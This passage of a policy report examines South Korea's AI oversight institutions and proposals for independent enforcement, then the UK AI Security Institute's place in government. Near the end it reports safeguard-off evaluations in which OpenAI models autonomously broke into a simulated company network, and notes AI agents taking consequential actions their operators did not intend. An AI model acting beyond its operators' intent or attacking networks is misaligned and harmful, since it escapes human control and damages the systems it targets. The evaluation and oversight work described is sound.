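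Since 11 September 2026, companies can be fined up to 10% of their total annual turnover for the most serious violations. The usual limit remains 3%. According to CyberEyeQ's *South Korea PIPA Takes Effect* (2026), the higher limit applies to repeated serious violations within three years, single incidents that affect at least 10 million people, and disregard of an earlier corrective order. Critics object that the money goes to the government and does nothing for victims, a complaint reflected in the title of Kim's *A ‘10% hacking fine’ that benefits only the government* (2026). An independent regulator is freer to punish companies, but victims also need compensation rules.

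The PIPC also does some promotional work. At its launch it planned to foster the privacy technology industry. In July 2026 it announced a support system for AI developers who face privacy risks and legal uncertainty. It also planned an exception that would let them use original personal data, under tailored safeguards, for AI with a public purpose (Bang Eun-joo, 2026, *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축*). Its chair, Song Kyung-hee, a former AI policy official at the science ministry, told the Assembly in October that the PIPC would adapt data protection rules to the age of AI, according to another article by Bang Eun-joo. Song also promised effective sanctions and quick investigations.

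These plans could give developers clearer rules without weakening protection. The proposed exception needs more care, because the PIPC would have to police data use that it had made easier. Still, the PIPC does not fund the developers or count their success as its own, so its conflict of interest is smaller than the science ministry's.

### Evidence from American agencies

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation later turned into a book (Carrigan 2017), tested whether regulatory agencies do worse when they also have another purpose. The White House budget office had scored nearly every US government programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and used the part of each score that measured whether the programme had met its goals, giving larger programmes more weight.

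| Type of agency | Agencies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and has another purpose | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored nine points below the other two groups combined. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for agencies' budgets and political leanings, and it stayed the same size in a comparison of agencies within the same department.

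The mixed agencies did about equally badly at regulation and at everything else, averaging 49.0 and 48.2. This fits poorly with the usual argument against dual mandates, which is that regulation suffers while promotion thrives. It suggests that separating the science ministry's two roles might improve promotion as well.

Carrigan also used staff surveys to test whether confused goals explained the gap. At mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% at other agencies. Adding this measure to the analysis reduced the estimated effect of mixing purposes by only 14%. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause, and Carrigan's main explanation is the difficulty of coordinating different kinds of work.

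These results have serious limits. Governments do not assign mandates at random and may give harder jobs to agencies with mixed mandates. Only eleven agencies did nothing but regulate. The scores came from a Republican White House and favoured agencies with conservative leanings. The other purposes also included tasks such as giving grants and collecting revenue, so the study does not isolate the effect of promoting an industry. It supports a general suspicion of mixed mandates but does not show how much safer Korean AI would become under a separate regulator.

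Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that, even without corruption or capture, an agency tends to neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This is because the agency's superiors reward what they can measure. The US Forest Service, for example, could count the timber it sold more easily than it could assess the health of wildlife, and it favoured timber for decades.

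The science ministry has the same problem with AI. It can count processors and compare benchmark scores more easily than it can count the accidents a safety rule prevented. Separating safety from promotion would give one organisation a reason to care about preventing accidents. Better measurement would also help, which is another reason for Korea AISI to publish detailed results.

### When separation helps and what it costs

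Biber thinks separation works best when the goals really conflict and the work can be divided. The US did this in 1974 when it split its Atomic Energy Commission, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to what became the Department of Energy. But Biber thinks it would be silly to have one agency for logging, another for mining and a third for grazing on the same land. They would have to negotiate constantly, and any agency created to coordinate them would face the same conflict.

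Carrigan found these costs in US offshore oil. Before 1982 one agency handled the work leading up to a drilling lease and another managed the lease itself. They fought over jurisdiction, duplicated some work and missed other tasks. The government combined their functions in the Minerals Management Service, then split that agency into three after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. The reorganisation took about eighteen months and produced an arrangement close to the one that had failed before 1982.

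Separating functions within one organisation can sometimes be enough. The Minerals Management Service kept most of its revenue collectors in Colorado, over a thousand miles from most of the offshore staff, and the two groups had different skills and jobs. South Korea's nuclear ministry tried a weaker separation in February 2011, putting promotion and safety in different bureaus. Both bureaus still answered to the same minister, and the IAEA's team found that this arrangement did not meet the agency's standards.

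Biber also describes arrangements in which one agency stays in charge and a second checks it, either by making non-binding comments on its decisions or by having the power to block them. Comments take few resources but are easy to ignore, while a veto is more effective but can lead to delay and litigation. Korea AISI is closer to a commenting agency, and a weak one, because the ministry it might criticise also influences its budget.

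In Carrigan's mathematical model, separating promotion from safety becomes more attractive when the same outside events help one goal and hurt the other. A sudden advance in AI does this because it gives the ministry better products to promote and safety officials more dangerous abilities to control. Combining the jobs makes more sense when events affect them in unrelated ways and the staff need to work closely together.

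Separating a regulator from the ministry that promotes a technology leaves open how independent the regulator should be from politicians. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) treats a regulator's relationship with its political overseers as a separate design choice. The nuclear commission's history supports this distinction, because the commission left a ministry that promoted nuclear technology but remained exposed to presidents and party politics.

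### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear power and the most capable AI systems could both cause rare but very serious harm that the public cannot assess beforehand. But a reactor stays in one place and cannot start without a licence, and South Korea's inspectors had 24 operating reactors to oversee in 2018. Anyone can copy a downloadable AI model, and a foreign developer can offer one in South Korea without building anything there. Many AI harms also resemble data protection violations more than nuclear accidents. An unfair hiring system, for example, hurts people one at a time and may never cause a visible disaster.

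A single AI regulator would therefore have to cover very different problems. The PIPC can deal with chatbots that misuse messages, but the law it enforces does not cover a model that helps someone make a toxin without using anyone's personal data. Giving the PIPC wider powers over AI would require a new statute and different experts.

The nuclear commission gained technical expertise by taking over an institute that had been independent of KAERI for two decades. The IAEA's team praised the institute's competence and its detailed safety assessments. By 2018 the commission had 764 employees and a budget of $158 million, figures that almost certainly include the technical institutes. Korea AISI is far smaller, so it has much less expertise to transfer to a new body.

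Knowledge about AI also goes out of date faster than knowledge about nuclear power, and much of it belongs to private companies abroad. Korea's AI evaluators lack the kind of legal authority that allowed nuclear inspectors to enter plants. Without rights of access and enough specialists, a new AI regulator would be independent but often uninformed. This is a reason to follow the order South Korea used in nuclear power, where it built up a separate technical institute before creating the commission, although the 21 years between those steps would be far too long for AI.

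The comparison between nuclear power and AI is strongest on the state's financial stake. The state owned the company that ran the reactors before 2011 and still owns it. Separating safety from promotion did not remove the government's interest in cheap electricity, but the official who ordered a shutdown no longer worked for a ministry that promoted nuclear power. If the state buys shares in the frontier AI project as planned, the science ministry will have a financial stake in a company it regulates. Its predecessor had no such stake in nuclear power because another ministry was in charge of the plants.

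## Proposals for more independent AI oversight in South Korea, and the replies

The most far-reaching proposal would move enforcement of the AI Basic Act from the science ministry to an independent authority. Four civil society groups proposed this before the Act passed, but the National Assembly left it out. Most later demands have been smaller, such as a separate budget for Korea AISI, a role for the National Human Rights Commission, or more staff for existing AI safety offices.

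### An independent authority to enforce the Act

On 31 October 2024, four civil society groups submitted a joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), on the eleven AI bills then before the National Assembly. The groups were the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They repeated a demand from July that an independent body enforce the law, supervise compliance and provide remedies.

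All eleven bills gave this job to the science ministry. Ten also placed a committee above the ministry, under the President or the prime minister, but the groups expected the ministry to do the actual work. They argued that the ministry leaned towards promoting the industry and had shown neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights.

The groups also wanted people harmed by AI to have a right to complain to the authority, as they do under the EU's AI Act. Most of the bills left it to private bodies to certify AI products, with the ministry's support. The groups wanted the authority to choose competent certifiers and keep checking their work.

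The groups did not say who would appoint the authority's leaders or how the state would fund it. The nuclear safety commission's fixed terms and ban on outside instructions offer a partial model, but its history also shows how much one president can shape such a body. The choice of the Human Rights Commission's eleven members is shared more widely, with the Assembly selecting four, the President four and the chief justice three.

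A new statute would have to establish the authority and give it its own line in the state budget. The Assembly would also have to replace the science minister with the authority in Articles 33 (confirming high-impact AI), 40 (investigations and orders) and 43 (fines) of the AI Basic Act. The Act's promotion chapter could stay as it is. The authority would draft the parts of the enforcement decree on companies' duties, although the Cabinet would still review them.

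The Assembly merged nineteen bills into the Act, according to the OECD, and kept the ministry in charge. It left out an idea from lawmaker Hwang Hee's bill, which had proposed a committee to mediate AI disputes and a right for users to object to high-risk AI.

A coalition called AI Civil Action, formed around late March 2026, has concentrated on changing the Act, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea Faces Discussion and Concerns Regarding an 'AI-Based Society'*. Its members complain that the ministry led the lawmaking and shut civil society out. The ministry has since opened a formal review of the Act to industry, academics and civil society, so critics can put the proposal to the ministry, though it would lose powers under the proposal.

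### The bills now before the Assembly

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, lawmakers filed nine bills to amend the Act. Ahn Se-jun (2026) described eight of them in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

| Sponsor | Main change |
|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won (People Power Party) | Let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety |
| Kim Hyun (Democratic Party) | Make companies set limits on what AI agents may do |
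| Chae Hyun-il (Democratic Party) | Require security reviews before public bodies use AI |
| Lee Hoon-ki (Democratic Party) | Confirm that developers may train AI on non-personal data |
| Kim Woo-young (Democratic Party) | Exempt simple AI-assisted editing from labelling |
| Ahn Cheol-soo (People Power Party) | Divide labelling duties between developers and service providers |
| Jeon Jong-deok (Progressive Party) | Add job placement, task allocation and staff management to high-impact AI |
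| Not named | Include children and teenagers among the groups vulnerable to AI |

On 7 August, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and seven were with the Assembly's science committee. None of the eight bills in the table would move enforcement to another body or take Korea AISI out of ETRI.

Several proposals would make the choice of enforcer more important. If Kim Sung-won's bill became law under the Act's present structure, the science ministry would probably decide which models were dangerous enough for the state to manage. By then, the ministry may be paying for a frontier model of its own. Jeon's bill would protect more workers on paper, but the ministry could again exclude much of the software by applying its guideline that only fully automated systems count.

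### Duplication, delay and the shortage of experts

Officials and companies have made several arguments in wider debates about AI law that also apply to a new authority.

The government wants to avoid duplicate rules. In November 2026, the presidential AI committee adopted a framework under which ministries should rely first on the AI Basic Act and existing laws, and write separate laws only where there are gaps, as in defence (Seoul Shinmun, *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비*, 2026). Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said companies should be able to predict the law and the public should feel secure (Cho Byeo-ri, *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*, 2026).

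This is a good argument against a second set of AI rules, but the four groups proposed keeping one set and changing who enforces it, so a company would send the same request to a different office. Duplication would become a problem if the ministry kept issuing its own guidelines or advising companies on what the Act meant, so a bill transferring enforcement would also need to end those functions. Even then, the new authority would have to settle its boundaries with the PIPC, the drug safety ministry and other regulators. Settling such boundaries took many years in nuclear safety.

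The committee's framework is also a reason for the Assembly to settle the matter soon, because if lawmakers put most new AI duties into the Basic Act, the science ministry's enforcement role will grow without anyone having decided that it should.

In March 2025 a senior ministry official defended the Act's original form by saying that AI was developing so fast that the government had chosen to pass the law first and improve it later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. That reasoning now supports the reformers' case, because the law has passed and the improvements are due. The Assembly can also move quickly. In December 2025 it combined nine bills into the Act's first amendment, which mainly supported promotion projects that the government had already announced, according to MLex (2025).

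Delay is still a drawback. A new authority might need a year or more to hire staff, write procedures and take over files, and meanwhile ministry officials might avoid difficult decisions that they expected to hand over. The Assembly could reduce these problems by setting a transfer date and keeping the ministry fully responsible until then. An early transfer would interrupt little enforcement because the ministry has paused most of it.

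The shortage of experts is harder to answer. NIA, which drafted the guideline on high-impact AI, has eight people working on the subject. All eight also have other jobs, and NIA's plan allots only about 30% of the work to high-impact AI (Choi Hyo-kyung, 2026, *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*). An authority that hired its own specialists from the same small pool could further weaken NIA and Korea AISI.

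The authority could instead take over the ministry's safety division and NIA's high-impact work, and ask Korea AISI to run technical tests. This would move existing experts to the authority without adding new ones. The shortage of experts also counts against the present arrangement, because the ministry has not built up the expertise that the arrangement's defenders want to protect.

No single agency is likely to have all the necessary skills. Kim Myung-joo, the director of Korea AISI, told Kim Dong-won that the institute could not do every safety evaluation itself. Someone who can judge whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals may know little about whether another makes teenagers addicted. The director wants specialist companies to do some of this work. An independent authority would then need the power over certifiers that the four groups proposed, because a testing company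 that depends on developers for business has its own conflict of interest.

### The argument from competitiveness

Industry objects mainly to the rules themselves. When the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, companies said the regulation would hurt their competitiveness, while civil society groups called it virtually non-existent (Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*).

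Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, went further at a seminar in October 2026. He argued that South Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself and only then consider slowing down and adding safeguards in line with global trends (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*). Upstage is one of the three companies still in the ministry's model competition, so it has a direct interest in the answer. His worry that a slower South Korea would depend more on foreign companies is still serious.

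An independent authority would enforce whatever duties the Assembly chose, including light ones. But companies could reasonably expect it to enforce them more strictly than a ministry that wants the industry to grow. Supporters should admit that stricter enforcement is part of the proposal's purpose and that it would delay some products.

ITIF criticizes the Act's regulations but praises South Korea's central planning and investment in AI, which a separate enforcer would not change. ITIF also wants regulators to examine how AI systems perform instead of collecting reports on companies' procedures. This would require more and better evaluators, so critics of the Act's burdens and of the ministry's lack of independence could both support a stronger Korea AISI.

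Clearer rules would also appeal to both sides. The 65 experts who began working on amendments in March 2025 wanted to define vague terms such as "high-impact", according to Asia Business Daily. Precise definitions in the Act would make compliance easier to plan and give any enforcer, independent or not, less room to favour an industry.

### A role for the Human Rights Commission or the PIPC

Jang Yeo-kyung, the executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, has proposed a more limited change. In a January 2026 interview with Kim Seong-i, *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), Jang argued that the Human Rights Commission must take part in assessing how AI affects people's rights, because a ministry with an industrial outlook should not run the assessments alone. Jang also wanted affected people to have a say in the assessments and a right to an explanation of a system's decisions, and wanted a regulator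 with the power to investigate.

The Assembly could amend Article 35 of the Act, which covers impact assessments, to require companies to send their assessments to the commission. It would also have to make the assessments compulsory. The commission recommended this before the Act passed, as the four groups noted in 2024.

The commission is independent of the science ministry, and the Assembly would not need to create a new body. However, the commission mostly makes recommendations. A minister can reject a formal recommendation but must explain why within 90 days. The commission's power to investigate private companies is largely limited to discrimination, so it could look into biased hiring software but could do little if an AI agent deleted someone's files.

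The rights commission's record on the AI Basic Act shows the value and the limits of advice. In September 2025 it asked the Assembly to be careful with a bill that would have suspended some of companies' duties under the Act, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). The duties took effect on time, though not necessarily because of the commission's opinion. The ministry then suspended fines on its own authority, and it made few of the changes to the decree that the commission wanted.

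The PIPC could take on more AI oversight, because it already investigates and fines companies. The Assembly might let it rule on cases where an AI system makes important decisions about individuals, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. These cases nearly always involve personal data, so the PIPC would need fewer new skills than it would to test frontier models.

But the PIPC has taken on a larger role in helping AI developers. In August 2026 the Assembly passed an amendment that lets developers use personal information for AI in the public interest, according to the PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). The PIPC presented the amendment as a legal basis for AI development. It can still enforce the conditions strictly, and its handling of the first complaints about the new exception will be useful evidence for anyone who wants to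 give it more power over AI.

Dividing enforcement this way would also leave a gap, because the science ministry would still enforce the safety duties for the largest models, where its plan to invest in a frontier model creates the most serious conflict of interest.

### Moving Korea AISI out of ETRI

The main proposal for Korea AISI is Lee Jeong-heon's call in September 2026 for a law that gives it control over its own budget and personnel. The simplest way would be to rewrite Article 12 of the AI Basic Act so that the state must maintain an institute. The Assembly could also make the institute a corporation and set out how the state appoints its director and funds its work.

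An institute separate from ETRI would likely take one of two legal forms. The Assembly could add the institute to the list of laboratories in the law on government-funded science institutes. This would make it ETRI's equal, but it would still answer to the science ministry through the research council. Alternatively, the Assembly could give the institute its own statute, as it did for the nuclear safety institute in 1990, and make it answer to the prime minister or an independent AI authority. This would take longer but would remove both ETRI and the ministry from the chain of command.

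Legal separation would not solve the staff shortage by itself. South Korea has six technical evaluators, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026). The British and American institutes are both inside government departments, so an institute can evidently grow large without being a separate corporation. A new corporation would also need accountants, lawyers and personnel staff, and with the present budget it might have to employ them instead of testers. Lee's proposal therefore makes most sense with a much larger budget.

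The institute might also lose contact with developers. Kim Myung-joo told Kim Dong-won that access to models would have to come partly through diplomacy. The science ministry does much of that diplomacy now, and a small independent institute could find it harder to get a meeting with a large American company.

This objection is partly right, but the ministry doesn't need to control the institute's budget or staff to keep negotiating access agreements, which the institute could then carry out. Developers that compete with ETRI might be more willing to share models with an institute outside it.

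The institute would find it harder to get access to models if it became part of an enforcement authority, because developers that submit models voluntarily would worry that each fault could lead to a fine. The law could keep the institute separate and require it to report only serious dangers to the authority, or it could give the authority a right to demand models, so that access no longer depended on developers volunteering. That right would work better against companies with offices in South Korea than against a foreign developer that could withhold its product from the country.

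Kim also wants companies to log the instructions an AI agent receives and the actions it takes, and foreign developers to share information when an accident harms people in South Korea. These measures would be useful whoever runs the institute, because without them investigators may be unable to tell whether the user or the system caused the harm.

### Safeguards within the present structure

The ministry could keep enforcement, and ETRI could keep the institute, if the law limited their power over the people in charge of safety. Lawmakers have mostly asked for resources. At the Assembly's annual audit of the ministry on 6 October 2026, Lee Joo-hee of the Democratic Party accused it of pressing only the accelerator on AI, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The ministry promised to announce safety measures in December.

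Nine days later Kim Sun-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party asked NIA for a dedicated unit and specialists on high-impact AI. NIA's president, Kim Hyung-chul, said the agency would consider hiring more people, according to Choi. Neither demand would make the staff more independent, but people with time to examine a case are less likely to accept a company's account of it.

In April 2025, civil society groups also asked the ministry to include people they had recommended in the drafting of the decree, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). The ministry later let civic groups nominate members to its panel on improving the Act. Such members can object to a bad rule and tell the public about it, but they can't stop the ministry from adopting it.

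Stronger protections would need to be in the law. An amended Article 12 could give Korea AISI's director a five-year term and list the only grounds for dismissal. It could require the ministry to send the Assembly the institute's original budget request along with any cuts the ministry made. It could also require the institute to publish its results within a set period, except for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The developer could correct mistakes in the results but could not veto their publication.

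The objections to a new authority are weak against these changes, which would not duplicate any regulation, use up scarce experts or require a long reorganisation. A duty to publish could make some developers refuse voluntary tests, so the Assembly might apply it first to publicly available models, which the institute can access without relying on developers' goodwill, and to state-funded models, where the state can make testing a condition of its support.

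The proposals' main limitation is that they would protect the evaluator without changing the enforcer's role. If a well-protected institute reported that a state-funded model was dangerous, the science minister would still decide whether to order its developer to act. The report would, however, make it harder for the minister to quietly do nothing.

### The presidential committee as a check

The presidential AI committee could arguably supervise the ministry without any new institution, because it ranks above the ministry on AI policy, includes people from outside government, and can require ministries to work on changes to the law.

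But its leaders, the President and Ha, share the ministry's main goal. Ha led the meeting that adopted the legislative framework in November 2026, and about 60 government members, private members and agency heads attended, according to Park Jong-jin. Many of the officials whose work an independent body would examine therefore took part.

Most of the twelve strategic areas in the action plan that the committee wrote with the ministry concern infrastructure, technology, talent and the use of AI in industry, government, culture and defence. Regulation appears under the heading "regulatory innovation", and safety appears in none of the twelve headings. Seventeen civil society groups objected that the draft emphasised development and use but did not adequately address AI's risks or companies' accountability, according to MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026).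 The committee's social subcommittee met People's Solidarity and other groups to discuss the draft, Digital Today reported.

In October 2026 the committee rejected calls to slow AI development. It wanted South Korea to build its own frontier models while improving verification and control even faster, according to Park Jong-jin's *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (2026). Ha said the country needed safe frontier AI to become one of the top three AI powers. That goal gives the committee a reason to support testing, but mainly when it helps South Korea compete.

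At the committee's seminar, Lee Han-wool of the AI security company Aim Intelligence called for South Korea to be able to assess and control AI models independently. Lee was talking about the country's own capacity, so an institute could meet that goal even if the science ministry decided what it tested and published.

The committee can help settle disputes between ministries and push the science ministry to change the law. It is poorly placed to judge whether the ministry has treated a company too leniently, because its chair appointed the minister and its own plan depends on the industry's success. The Act's recusal rules don't solve this problem, because they can exclude a member with a stake in a particular matter, but the whole committee shares the goal of helping the industry succeed.

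### The hiring complaint under an independent authority

In the invented case of Maru's hiring software, the science ministry decided the product was not high-impact because a recruiter makes the final choice. An independent authority like the one the four groups wanted would take over most of the decisions that led to this result.

| Decision | Now | With an independent authority |
|---|---|---|
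| List hiring as a high-impact field | National Assembly | National Assembly |
| Issue the guideline on which hiring software counts | Science ministry | Authority |
| Answer Maru's request for confirmation | Science ministry | Authority |
| Investigate the applicant's complaint | Science ministry | Authority |
| Order changes or impose a fine | Science ministry | Authority |
| Extend the pause on fines | Science ministry | Authority |
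| Punish misuse of the applicant's data | PIPC | PIPC |
| Give Maru grants or other support | Science ministry | Science ministry |

The authority could withdraw the guideline that covers only fully automated hiring. It could ask Maru how often recruiters open applications with low scores, and treat the software as high-impact if they rarely do. The ministry's view that employers who use such software are merely "users" also comes from a guideline, so the authority could decide that these employers have duties too. None of this would require the Assembly to change the definition of high-impact AI.

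The authority might still agree with the ministry, concluding that a human decision is enough protection or that the duties would cost small employers too much. The applicant would then lose again, but the officials making the decision would not also be responsible for helping companies like Maru grow.

Giving the case to the PIPC under current law would help less. South Korea's data protection law lets people refuse an important decision or ask for an explanation of it only if a fully automated system made it, so the recruiter's final choice would also be an obstacle there. The Assembly would have to change both that rule and the regulator.

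Applicants also need to know that software scored their applications before they can complain about it. The four groups wanted companies that use AI to tell the people it affects. Without such a duty, most rejected applicants would have no reason to contact any authority. Until the Assembly adds that duty, an independent enforcer would have to look for cases itself. Article 40 already permits an investigation when the enforcer suspects a violation, so it could start by asking large employers which software they use.

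## The UK institute inside the department that promotes AI

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent more than two and a half years inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also ran the government's plans for growth through AI. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved both the institute and the AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

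Britain therefore keeps its evaluator close to the officials who promote AI, as South Korea does with Korea AISI. But Britain has no equivalent of the AI Basic Act, and separate regulators enforce the laws that apply to AI.

### From DSIT to the Cabinet Office

The government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments could run tests that relied on secret national security knowledge. The need for secrecy is a good reason to make the evaluator a public body, but not to put it under the minister responsible for AI growth.

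Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's current name in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. In his statement to MPs (Parallel Parliament, 2025), he began with the government's AI growth plan, then said none of it was possible unless Britain could reduce the risks of AI. The research group AI Now objected to the institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military uses of AI.

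The reorganisation of July 2026 put AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the UK AISI in the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Cabinet Office also shares control of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies. The fund is a mild conflict of interest for now, because the best-known frontier models come from American companies. The conflict would become serious if the fund backed a British developer whose models the institute tested.

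Jade Leung's jobs show how closely the government has combined AI security with AI promotion. Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Leung with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres. The double role gave the institute direct access to the prime minister, but it also made one of its leaders partly responsible for growth policy. Leung is now the institute's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser.

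Henry de Zoete is the institute's director. Adam Beaumont was interim director in early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The institute has about 200 technical evaluators, compared with South Korea's six, according to Edaily. Its current budget is harder to establish. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the government's latest Budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it gives no separate figure for the institute.

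### The promise of independence

In November 2024, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a coming AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body. Ministers fund such a body and set its general purpose but do not run it day to day. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* quotes him as saying the change would give the institute "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". The bill would also make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

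Kyle repeated the promise to MPs that December but said the testing code would be no stricter once it became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). The government also told the Commons science committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*).

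The commitment then faded:

- On 3 February 2025 the government still told Parliament that it would legislate and strengthen the institute, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).
- In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, did not commit to any and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it.
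- In October 2025 Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords a similar answer about binding regulatory functions.
- By December 2025 an MP was regretting that the government would introduce no AI bill that session, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

The UK government promised to establish the institute in law and to put it at arm's length from government. It has done neither, and has instead moved the institute to a department closer to the prime minister.

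Proposals to make the institute independent differ on whether it should regulate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours an arm's-length body without regulatory powers, which would make it easier to keep developers' cooperation. ControlAI's *UK DIP Brief* proposes turning the institute into a regulator that can enforce safety standards, which would let it act on bad test results.

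### Access to models and partnerships with developers

The UK AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, several developers accepted the idea of government testing, but MPs found in 2024 that some had not given the institute access to their models before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*.

When companies do cooperate, the institute can run tests that ordinary customers cannot. For example, it has tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off to find out what the models could do if someone got past those safeguards.

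In September 2026 the White House reportedly interrupted this cooperation by asking the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Arm's-length status alone would not have prevented this, because it protects a body only from its own ministers. A legal right to test models would have given the developers a reason to refuse the American request, though Britain would have trouble enforcing it against a company willing to delay its British release.

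The government also has commercial relationships with the companies whose models it tests. In DSIT's press release announcing the institute's new name, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed using the company's assistant, Claude, in public services and promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations. According to its website, the institute itself has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

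These agreements probably improve the institute's access to models, since a company that wants government business has a reason to cooperate. They also give ministers a reason to prefer raising problems with the company privately to publishing a critical report. As a simple protection, the institute could list the government's agreements with a developer in each report on that developer's models.

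### What the institute's record shows

The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed to be difficult to attack, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

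GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is good evidence that ability has increased rapidly, but it does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

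The report is also useful evidence that the institute is independent of industry. The institute named the developer and the models, described the attack and disclosed its own error. By contrast, Korea AISI's joint report with Singapore identified the models only as A, B and C.

However, the AI Security Institute tested the models without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the report does not show whether those safeguards work. The finding also did not embarrass ministers, who were already warning about cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Rejecting a developer's claim of safety just before a launch would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

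In a letter of 29 November 2026, the institute's directors bluntly warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that nobody knows how to make sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. The warning was awkward for the government, which wants public services to adopt AI quickly.

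But Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and used it to support his call for an international agreement. The letter therefore shows that the institute can give frank advice to a prime minister who wants it, but its freedom to publish against a prime minister's wishes remains untested.

The institute has also reported a failure of its own, which an evaluator concerned only with its reputation would not have done. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend.

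It has been slower to answer to Parliament. The Commons business committee asked for a meeting in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs were away. The committee's chair complained to de Zoete that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute gave evidence on 13 October, alongside senior government officials.

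On balance, the UK AISI is more independent in practice than its legal position suggests, particularly from developers. No public evidence shows that ministers have changed or blocked a finding, but they have had few obvious reasons to do so.

### The critics and the government's replies

In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, as calling the government's approach to AI "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The member added that the institute considered the approach chronically insufficient. This criticism is more about Britain's lack of AI legislation than about the UK AISI's place in government, so moving the UK AISI to arm's length would address little of it.

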